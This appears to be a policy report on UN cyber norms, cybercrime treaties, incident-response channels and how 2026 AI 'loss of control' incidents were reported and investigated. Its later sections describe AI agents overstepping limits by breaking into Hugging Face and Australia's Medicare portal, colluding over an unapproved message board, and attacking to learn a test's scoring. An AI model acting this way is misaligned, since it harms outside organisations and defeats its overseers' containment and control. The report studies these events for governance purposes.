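Governments have used the norm on territory less. CircleID's *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, an opinion piece, argues that they have never applied it. Its main example is the fraud compounds of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which have taken an estimated $75 billion from victims since 2020 while local authorities tolerated or even protected the compounds.

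### From expert groups to a permanent forum

The next group of experts broke up in June 2017 because its members could not agree on how the law of self-defence and the law of war apply online. In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival processes, an expert group favoured by the United States and a working group proposed by Russia and open to every UN member. Both produced agreed reports in 2021. The experts' report explains what following each norm would involve in practice.

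A second open-ended working group then met until 11 July 2025, when it adopted its final report by consensus, according to Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*. The group's main result was a permanent forum, usually called the Global Mechanism, so governments no longer have to renegotiate a mandate every few years. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* describes it as a subsidiary body of the General Assembly that reports to the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and security. It holds a full session once a year and has two thematic groups, one on the rules themselves and one on helping countries build their defences.

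The Global Mechanism's opening meeting in March 2026 ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. The first full session, from 20 to 24 July, went better, with 324 statements, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). The chair then asked delegates not to negotiate every word of her plan for the thematic groups, which had no earlier model to follow. The groups first meet from 7 to 11 December, and any results will need consensus at the full session in 2027.

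The main dispute is over whether the rules should be legally binding. Namib Online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), which carries a Russian account of the July session, reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements. Most Western governments would rather states follow the existing norms. EU Cyber Direct's *The Permanent Turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* concludes that the new forum has inherited such divisions intact. A treaty would give victims a stronger legal position, but compliance would be at least as hard to verify as it is for the ban on biological weapons, because code is easier to hide or destroy than a laboratory.

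The forum has also excluded many of the people who handle attacks. Member states blocked 50 of the 92 non-governmental organisations that applied to take part in 2026, and Russia alone objected to 43, according to *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026). A single state can exclude an organisation without giving a reason. The applicants included security companies and incident responders, who often learn of an attack before governments do.

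### How a message passes through the contact directory

The most practical thing the Global Mechanism inherited is a directory of national contact points. The working group agreed in 2022 to create it, and it opened in May 2024. By then 92 states had named contacts (Digital Watch, *Global POC directory established by OEWG on ICT security*, 2024), and by October 2025 more than 120 had (Digital Watch, *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, 2025). A state can name a diplomat, a technical expert or both.

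Suppose an attacker is using servers in Malaysia to disrupt hospitals in Ghana, and Ghanaian officials do not know whom to call. The directory would work roughly like this:

1. A Ghanaian official looks up Malaysia's contacts on the directory's restricted website.
2. Ghana writes to them directly. Server addresses and logs go to the technical contact, and the diplomatic contact becomes involved if the case is serious enough for the foreign ministries.
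3. Malaysia's contact confirms receipt. Under the 2021 guidance, this does not mean that Malaysia accepts Ghana's account.
4. The contact passes the request to an agency that can act on it, and tells Ghana what help to expect and when.

The UN's disarmament office maintains the list but does not handle the messages or judge who is right. It also sends "ping" tests, which measure how long a contact takes to answer a message, according to UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute. The tests reveal outdated telephone numbers, which could otherwise go unnoticed until an emergency.

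The European Union sees the directory as most useful where two countries have no bilateral or regional contact, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*. In a July 2026 debate transcribed by the UN, Vanuatu pointed out that governments are creating several channels at once, including the directory, a police network under the new cybercrime convention and direct links between response teams, and asked for coherence. In a small country, the same few officials may have to answer all of them. About 70 UN members had not named a contact for the directory by October 2025, and those that have are not obliged to reply.

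### Why no UN body names the attacker

The 2015 and 2021 reports leave attribution to the victim state. Under the 2021 guidance, that state should weigh the technical evidence, the scale and impact of the incident, its wider context and what it learns from consulting the other government. Both reports caution that an attack launched from a country's territory may not be enough to blame that country's government, and that accusations "should be substantiated". Neither report assigns anyone to check the evidence.

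Governments have several reasons to keep control over attribution. The best evidence often comes from spying on the attacker, and an intelligence service can lose its source if that evidence is published. States also want to decide for themselves when to accuse another government, since an accusation can damage trade or peace talks. Any UN attribution body would need the support of states that other members regularly accuse of hacking. In July 2026 Russia complained that "baseless accusations" were wasting the Global Mechanism's time, after Italy had mentioned attacks on Ukraine's infrastructure. Ukraine answered that public attribution is a form of joint protest against behaviour that endangers everyone.

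Most proposals for an attribution body have come from outside governments. In February 2017 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called for an independent organisation that would investigate attacks by states and publish the evidence, and he compared the organisation to the IAEA. Later that year researchers at RAND proposed a consortium of companies and academics that would exclude governments. The consortium would be better protected from political pressure, but it would lack access to intelligence and could not require anyone to hand over data.

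Neither proposal led to such an organisation. Security companies publish their own findings, which are often good, but most of these companies sell to governments and some depend heavily on one country's contracts. The OPCW's attribution team would be a better model in principle, but creating it took a majority vote, and the Global Mechanism decides by consensus.

### The police route

Police had an international channel for cyber incidents before diplomats did. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, has about 80 parties, including the United States and Japan but not Russia, China or India. Parties must outlaw breaking into computer systems, interfering with data and similar offences, and must help one another collect electronic evidence.

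Under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention, each party must have a contact point that police in other countries can reach at any hour. Speed matters because internet companies delete many logs after days or weeks. If police in Japan trace an intruder to a server in Germany, they can ask the German contact point to have the hosting company preserve the data for at least 60 days. Japan normally receives the contents only after making a formal request for legal assistance, a process that can take months. But if the preserved records show that the intruder came through a third country, Germany can quickly give Japan enough information to trace the intruder there.

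Russia never joined the Budapest Convention. It objected to a provision that lets police obtain some data stored abroad without asking the other government, if a person who may lawfully disclose the data consents. It campaigned instead for a UN treaty, the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted on 24 December 2024. The new treaty also creates a round-the-clock network, according to CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*, and could extend this kind of cooperation to countries that will not join a European treaty.

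The UN convention is not yet in force and will take effect 90 days after the 40th ratification. Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports that 72 states signed it when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. In March 2026 it had 74 signatories and only Qatar had ratified it, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. Azerbaijan ratified it on 15 April, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. Vietnam became the third state to ratify two days later, according to VOV World's *Vietnam promotes global participation in UN Convention against Cybercrime* (2026). The convention remains open for signature until 31 December 2026.

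The United States, Canada and New Zealand did not sign the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dispatch from Hanoi*, which warns that governments could use it for censorship, excessive surveillance or the pursuit of critics abroad. The American absence matters most for AI misuse, because the records of most leading AI companies are in the United States. Police in Budapest Convention countries can already request those records from the United States, but police elsewhere need a separate agreement or voluntary American cooperation.

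Both treaties depend on governments that want to cooperate. A state that protects a gang can ignore a request or answer it so slowly that the evidence disappears.

### What response teams do in the first hours

The US Defense Department funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University, after a self-copying program crippled thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet, in November 1988. Robert Morris, an American graduate student, had released the program, apparently meaning it to be harmless, but an error made it copy itself far too often. The new team's job was to coordinate the response to future emergencies, and other countries set up their own teams. Since 1990 many of them have worked together in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which has several hundred member teams.

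When a hospital reports an attack, the national team first establishes which machines the intruder has reached and whether the attack is still going on. It helps the hospital disconnect those machines, block the intruder's addresses and change stolen passwords, and tries to preserve copies of the affected systems as evidence. Meanwhile, it sends other teams technical traces, such as server addresses and the digital fingerprints of malicious files, so that they can search their own networks. If the attack comes through a server abroad, the national team asks its counterpart there to have the hosting company shut the server down. Messages carry colour labels that set how widely recipients may share them, from red for named individuals only to clear for everyone.

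Technical response does not require agreement on who is responsible. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in Britain's health service. Within hours a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address he had found in the code, which stopped most of the spread. The United States publicly blamed North Korea seven months later. Responders needed to know how the program worked, regardless of who had released it or whether the release was deliberate.

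Teams also cooperate because each may later need help, and sending a warning takes little effort. The norm against attacking response teams protects this trust, and the 2021 report urges governments not to politicise them. Politics can still affect their cooperation. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members.

AI may weaken the traces that response teams rely on. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* warns that AI tools may rewrite their own code to get past known defences. A fingerprint taken from one victim's files might then match nothing on the next victim's network. In that case, teams would have to share descriptions of the attacker's behaviour, which take longer to write and check.

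### An agent that nobody told to break in

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Kenyan ministry while working on an unrelated task, much as an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. Response teams could help Kenya in the usual way. The UN norms fit such a case less well, and Kenya might struggle to show that any wrongful act had taken place.

An "internationally wrongful act" is an act of a state, which the company's break-in almost certainly is not, so the norm on territory, read literally, would not apply. However, the 2021 experts wrote that a state should not permit a "non-State actor" to use its territory for such acts. That makes sense only if "internationally wrongful act" includes conduct that would be wrongful if a state did it.

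Even on that reading, governments disagree about whether break-ins that cause no damage violate sovereignty. France said in 2019 that any cyberattack by another state on French systems breaches its sovereignty. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that existing law contains no such specific rule for cyberspace. If the agent only copied files, Kenya's complaint would depend on whether the American government shared France's view or Britain's.

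The norm on critical infrastructure is also hard to use, because it covers only activity that a state carries out or knowingly supports. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues more broadly that cyber norms presume an action originates from human intent. Criminal law has a similar gap, because both cybercrime treaties define illegal access as an intentional act. Under the Budapest Convention, a company's liability also depends on an offence by someone who works for it.

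The police channels would probably still open, because nobody knows at first that the intruder is an AI system. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July 2026, the company reported the break-in to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it (Foundation for American Innovation, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, 2026). The difficulty would come later, if prosecutors found no one who had intended a crime and another government asked why it should keep sending evidence.

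The home government probably did not know, at least at first. The 2021 guidance applies when a state is aware of a wrongful act or another party has notified it of one in good faith, and states are not expected to monitor everything on their networks. A general awareness that AI agents sometimes break out would not be enough for the guidance to apply, because it concerns particular acts that are under way. CircleID calls for the Global Mechanism to define how much knowledge is enough.

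Under this standard, a government that requires AI companies to report incidents would learn of a break-in early and be expected to act, while one that doesn't require reports could plead ignorance. The *Corfu Channel* judgment limits that excuse because it allows a court to infer knowledge from the circumstances. A government would find it harder to claim ignorance after each similar incident its companies disclosed.

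An article in Just Security argues that international law may already place a broader duty on states, requiring them to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents and to try to prevent harm abroad from malfunctions as well as misuse. Governments would then be responsible for precautions before any incident. This is a sensible aim for a new agreement, but governments that regard due diligence online as only a non-binding norm are unlikely to agree that it already requires them to try to prevent harm from faulty software.

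Under the guidance, the home government should acknowledge Kenya's message, take reasonable steps within its capacity to end the activity, and help establish what happened. In this case it would press the company to stop the agent, cancel any passwords the agent had obtained, keep the logs and tell Kenya what the agent had copied. The company would probably do most of this when first asked.

If the company refused, the government would need a domestic law that let it act. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether the main American law against computer break-ins could apply to a company whose agent acted without instructions. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes the law professor Gabriel Weil as saying that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law currently treats an AI agent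 very differently.

A warning also changes the home government's legal position. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the conduct, from legal causation, meaning that the link was direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. Washington could hardly have foreseen the first break-in, but it could foresee further damage once Kenya had sent the agent's address and a log of its actions.

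Kenya might also write to the wrong government. If the agent ran on a rented server in Ireland, the traffic would appear to come from there. The guidance covers activity that passes through a state's territory, so Ireland should help to shut down the server. But only the United States could put legal pressure on the developer. If the agent had copied itself to servers in twenty countries, Kenya would need a contact in each, and some might not be in the directory.

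If the home government, the United States, does nothing, Kenya could expel diplomats or restrict trade where its treaties allow. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts that a victim state may use to make another state keep its obligations. Kenya could take them only if the United States had breached a binding duty, and ignoring a norm does not count as such a breach.

The better legal basis for urgent action might be necessity, under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles. A state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger and does not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Necessity does not depend on anyone else having done wrong, so it suits an accident. An agent shutting down Kenya's power stations might justify disabling a server in another country, but stolen statistics would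 not.

### The five tasks

Response teams are the best channel for warnings, since they exchange them within hours and accept reports from companies as well as governments. The UN directory adds an official route for countries without such contacts. Neither route is backed by a duty to report that binds every state, and a company whose AI agent has entered a foreign network could stay silent unless the law of its own country or the victim's country required it to report the incident.

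Response teams also provide most of the help. Under the 2021 guidance, a state that receives a request should offer whatever help it can but need not guarantee a result. Many poorer countries have small teams, and in July 2026 many delegations asked the Global Mechanism for training and equipment. Private security firms provide some of the missing help to victims that can pay.

Police handle the investigation and can use the two cybercrime treaties to have evidence preserved abroad. This works reasonably well between cooperative countries when a crime is suspected. After a loss-of-control incident, the most useful records are the developer's training and test results, but neither treaty gives a foreign government a right to them if nobody is suspected of an offence.

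Victims, their allies and private researchers are still responsible for attributing cyberattacks. If a runaway AI agent carried out the attack, its developer can often confirm this from its own logs, so the main problem is getting the right company to check.

No UN cyber forum can compel a response, and prosecutors can usually reach only suspects who travel or whose governments hand them over. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over attacks that included the Ukrainian power cuts, and none has stood trial. An AI company is easier to reach, since it has offices, assets and customers in countries with working courts. A judge there could order the company to shut down an agent or pay for the damage, if national law gave the victim a claim.

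## Loss of control: who was told and who investigated in 2026

In the two best-documented loss-of-control incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI began the test runs that led to the attack on Hugging Face. It was testing how well several of its models could hack, and it meant to keep the agents apart from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July agents began attacking Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. About 700 agents took part.

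Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and contained it. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in and that it had informed law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had evidence of tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend but did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day. Until then, the FBI had a complaint about an unknown attacker, and OpenAI held the records that could identify it.

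In May, agents in OpenAI's research environment found unexpected ways to contact one another, and in early July some of them caused an outage in one of the company's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warnings, and that its agents also got into other outside organisations' systems. A common international record of near misses, as proposed in Eurasia Review, would be meant for events like these, but it could include only those a company had recognised as warnings.

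### Investigators by invitation

Hugging Face published a technical account in late July, after working with outside forensic specialists. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, after consulting the security company CrowdStrike. The same day, METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request (Fortune, 2026).

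Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood. They describe the terms of their investigation in some detail:

- They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days and invited them back after they raised questions about the data.
- They were to answer seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose. Earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope.
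- OpenAI gave them the contents of the message board and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done and reasoned. This was too much to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call often unreliable.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important, and they said that it had not, except where the report notes it.
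- They took no fee, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

On these terms, Wijk and colleagues produced a detailed account of a very complicated event within about six weeks, and they describe OpenAI as very forthcoming. But they did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out, so they could not confirm its claims. They also admit that they worried their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stand by their conclusions. An accident investigator with legal powers has less reason to worry about this. The Dutch Safety Board, for example, did not need an airline's goodwill to examine what happened to flight MH17.

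METR wants future investigations to look for root causes. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. Such an investigation would be far more intrusive than reading logs, because a developer's training methods are among its most valuable secrets. A company might grant this access once to investigators it knows and trusts, but it would be much less likely to grant it to an international team that included its competitors' governments.

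The published accounts also changed after they appeared. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. OpenAI also said that incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular were separate. Dubach reasonably argues that dated corrections are a sign of honest reporting. But no official body kept a single version of the facts, and a foreign government trying to follow the case had to compare several companies' web pages.

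### The Medicare portal

The Australian incident began with an ordinary research task. OpenAI had asked an agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, as TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. In November the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence, in Australian time:

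- 19 June: The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then gets into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieves both public and non-public data.
- 12 August: By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in, which it found while looking back over billions of agent runs.
- 10 September: At 2.42 a.m. OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Nobody notices the email that day.
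- 11 September: Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- 15 September: The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness.
- 19 September: The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute have now heard of the incident, nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public on 23 September (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese described it in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's slow disclosure.

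The email came 83 days after the break-in. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for 29 days without telling Australia, and during that time it published its report on Hugging Face. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Altman in early September, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the incident by then. The independent investigation did not cover the Australian break-in because the period OpenAI chose for it began a week after the break-in.

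The email's wording probably slowed the response. OpenAI's security team first called the matter "a security vulnerability", the usual term for a flaw that somebody has found, and only then explained that a model had already used it. Services Australia handled the email as a tip about a flaw. The news then went from the agency to the national cyber centre, then to a minister and finally to Albanese, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, a Romanian report that draws on the BBC. OpenAI could have shortened this chain by writing to the cyber centre directly.

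### The hearing and the review

In October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary committee on AI. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it was better to share partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email.

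In September the government mentioned Medicare and three other systems that might be affected. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites. TechRadar's list includes services for crime statistics, health reporting and bushfire history. OpenAI said its agents had not seen individual medical or criminal records. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. Anthropic told the same committee that it had found no cases involving Australian government websites.

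A parliamentary committee therefore got an explanation from a foreign AI company within weeks, which no body under the Biological Weapons Convention could have required. The committee probably could not have forced an American executive to attend, but OpenAI had customers in Australia and a reputation to repair. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company had already apologised and promised a task force to help prevent further attacks.

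The government held its own inquiry at the same time. The Prime Minister's department ran it with the cyber coordinator, the Office of AI, the electronic intelligence agency, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). On 10 November Albanese published 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but kept the full report secret, apparently for national security reasons. Marles said the report showed Australia's cyber agencies were among the best in the world. Emails the government released two weeks later are less flattering. Services Australia, one of the reviewers, had left the warning unread in its inbox.

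The review recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour as well as break-ins by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review sets no reporting rule or start date, although some press reports described the recommendation as a new duty. The government's own plans go further. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it wants a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to notify it "rapidly" or refuse independent checks of their models. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

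Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report. They have a commercial reason to, since a company that reports voluntarily takes criticism that a silent competitor avoids. The Australian plan would also partly protect companies from penalties if they report in time. This should encourage early notice, but it could also protect a company that had been careless for months, as long as it reported promptly.

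### Other disclosures

Anthropic made a similar admission on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents dating back to April. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case.

| Case | When it happened | When it became public | How the news came out | Worldwide body told |
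|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | From 11 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement and the public; OpenAI then identified its agents | None known |
| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | 19 June | 23 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia; Albanese told the public | None known; Albanese raised it in a UN speech |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic announced it | None known |

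The companies that built the agents supplied the decisive information in all three cases. Outsiders can sometimes find an incident first, as the research firm Transluce did in the case of Canada's archives, but they can report only what they happen to see, and nobody has to act on their warnings.

No worldwide body had the job of receiving these reports. The UN's scientific panel has since written about the incidents, but its role is to advise governments. The new US-China channel for AI incidents connects only those two governments, so it would not have helped the Australian government.

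### Warning or faulty tests

People who accept the same facts disagree about how alarming they are. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and suggests it might be the last such warning. The main evidence for this reading is how the agents behaved once they had the opportunity. Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. They divided the work among themselves, and some put their own test results at risk to gather information for the others. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

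Others, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, see engineering failures in the way companies set up their tests. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of models with reduced safeguards and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Its barriers between agents did not work, and it overlooked signs of trouble for weeks. Anthropic's incidents also happened in badly configured tests. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. In this view, the remedy is better isolation and monitoring, which ordinary security engineers know how to provide.

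The Medicare case is harder to explain this way because nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. But the agent lacked the safeguards of a public model, so the case does not show that products on sale would do the same. Kwon described the incident as accidental, and Albanese called its direct effects minor.

Poor test design explains how the agents got out, but not why so many of them attacked another company once they could. To settle that, researchers would have to test whether the same models still look for ways around a refusal when they are properly isolated and have their usual safeguards. Only the developers can currently run most of those experiments, so the disagreement is partly about access. Root-cause investigations of the kind METR proposes would help resolve it.

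The incidents also bear on where the threshold for "loss of control" should lie. OpenAI could presumably have shut its agents down at any time, so neither case meets the strictest definition. But a company can only stop an agent if it knows what the agent is doing. OpenAI took about nine days to learn that its agents had begun attacking Hugging Face, and almost eight weeks to learn about the Medicare incident.

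### The five tasks

Whether organisations were told about these incidents depended on the companies' goodwill. Each of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI contacted knows about its own case, and probably only OpenAI can compare them all. If a single body had received all the notices, it could have told governments which kinds of system the agents tended to enter and whether the incidents were getting worse. Australia's planned reporting duty would not provide this overview by itself, because a national regulator would hear mainly about incidents that affect its own country.

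Help came mostly from private firms and the company responsible. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists, and OpenAI offered to brief Services Australia and provide evidence. Services Australia had its own security staff, who worked on the portal once they found the email. A poorer country's health ministry might have nobody to read such an email or check its claims, and would then depend entirely on the developer's account of what its agent did.

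OpenAI told the Australian committee that its own review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 specialised processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. An international team could not repeat that work, but it could realistically check the company's methods and examine samples of the data, as METR and Redwood did. It would need a legal right to choose the samples and enough qualified people to do the work. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the Australian government would find those people.

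OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had carried out both break-ins, but legal responsibility remains unclear. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. The review therefore recommended considering a new offence for companies that develop a model that causes harm without taking reasonable steps to prevent that harm. The offence would not require proof that anyone intended the break-in.

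No international body tried to compel OpenAI to act. The company voluntarily postponed the launch of a new model a few days after Albanese's disclosure, citing safety concerns. National penalties may work better for Australia, since OpenAI wants to do business there. A small country that brings the company little revenue would have much less leverage and have to rely on the United States to act.

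## Loss of control: the international bodies with a partial mandate

A small country harmed by an American company's AI agent could complain to several international AI bodies. None of them is responsible for responding to a loss-of-control incident, though most cover some part of it. They differ most in what they can make a company do. Some only bring governments together to talk, while others test models, review research or count incidents. The European Union's AI Office can also demand records from a company and fine it for refusing.

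| Body | Who belongs | Main work | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Reviews research | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Discusses policy | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories at its launch, including China | Shares technology, discusses policy | None known |
| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | Compares ways of testing models | None of its own |
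| OECD | 38 mostly rich countries | Records incidents, sets common terms | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Signatories in Europe and elsewhere | Sets human rights duties for governments | Only through national law |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission | Enforces EU law on AI models | Can demand records, test models and seek fines |

### The UN's scientific panel

Both UN bodies date from 26 August 2025, when governments adopted the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and writes one summary report a year and shorter briefs on particular subjects. Its reports may inform policy but may not prescribe it.

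Secretary-General António Guterres picked the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved his list by 117 votes to 2 (AP, 2026), with the United States and Paraguay voting against. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, said her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Two American and two Chinese experts sit on the Panel, so it has members who know both countries' AI industries despite the US government's opposition.

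The Panel's September 2026 brief on AI agents is the closest thing to an official international account of the attack on Hugging Face. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel, said loss of control could result when a system has a misaligned goal, is capable enough to pursue it, and operates in surroundings that allow it to. He said all three conditions had occurred together that summer in a real system outside the laboratory, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

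Investigators need different evidence for each condition. Outside testers can measure a model's capabilities, and security engineers can examine the barriers around it. But investigators would need the developer's training records to learn where a misaligned goal came from. The Panel has no right to see those records, so it cannot settle the serious questions it can raise about how companies train agents, as it did in September.

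The Panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI did stop its agents, but the Panel notes that this does not guarantee that people can keep such agents under control, so it treats the attack as a warning about a path to losing control. This reading is sensible, but the word "reliably" makes the definition hard to apply to a single event. Reliability can be judged only over many cases, so a body using the definition would need a common record of near misses, which does not yet exist.

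### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, academics and campaign groups. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Panel presented its preliminary report there and that Guterres announced several initiatives, including a pledge on child safety and a global fund for AI.

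The attack on Hugging Face began four days after that session ended, and the next regular session is not until May 2027, in New York. Participants in a yearly meeting can compare lessons from several incidents, but yearly meetings are too infrequent to help during one.

The General Assembly will partly fill the gap on 15 December 2026 with an informal plenary, a meeting of all members that does not adopt resolutions. The meeting, on responsible AI, is meant to build political support before the May session, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. In November, Guterres asked governments to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, the Greek news site myportal.gr reports. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

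Lack of interest in AI is no longer the obstacle at the UN, but agreement on what the UN should do about it has not grown as fast. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by the New York University research centre NYU CIC, counts 128 of 194 speakers who mentioned AI in the Assembly's annual debate in September, up from five delegations four years earlier.

The draft resolution that the UN (2025) published that July limited the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. If a defence ministry lost control of its AI agents, governments would have to discuss the incident elsewhere, most likely in the Security Council or in talks on military AI.

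### The vote of November 2026

The August 2025 resolution passed by consensus. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus as a sign that the UN was still relevant to fast-moving technology. Fifteen months later Russia proposed a resolution supporting the same two bodies, and member states were divided over it.

The Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved Russia's draft on 24 November by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on the UN's press release, gives 47 abstentions. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) gives the Russian count of 42. The UN's figure is probably right, since it brings the total to 183 states, the same as in another committee vote at that meeting. The draft passed on either count, but fewer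 than half of the UN's 193 members voted for it.

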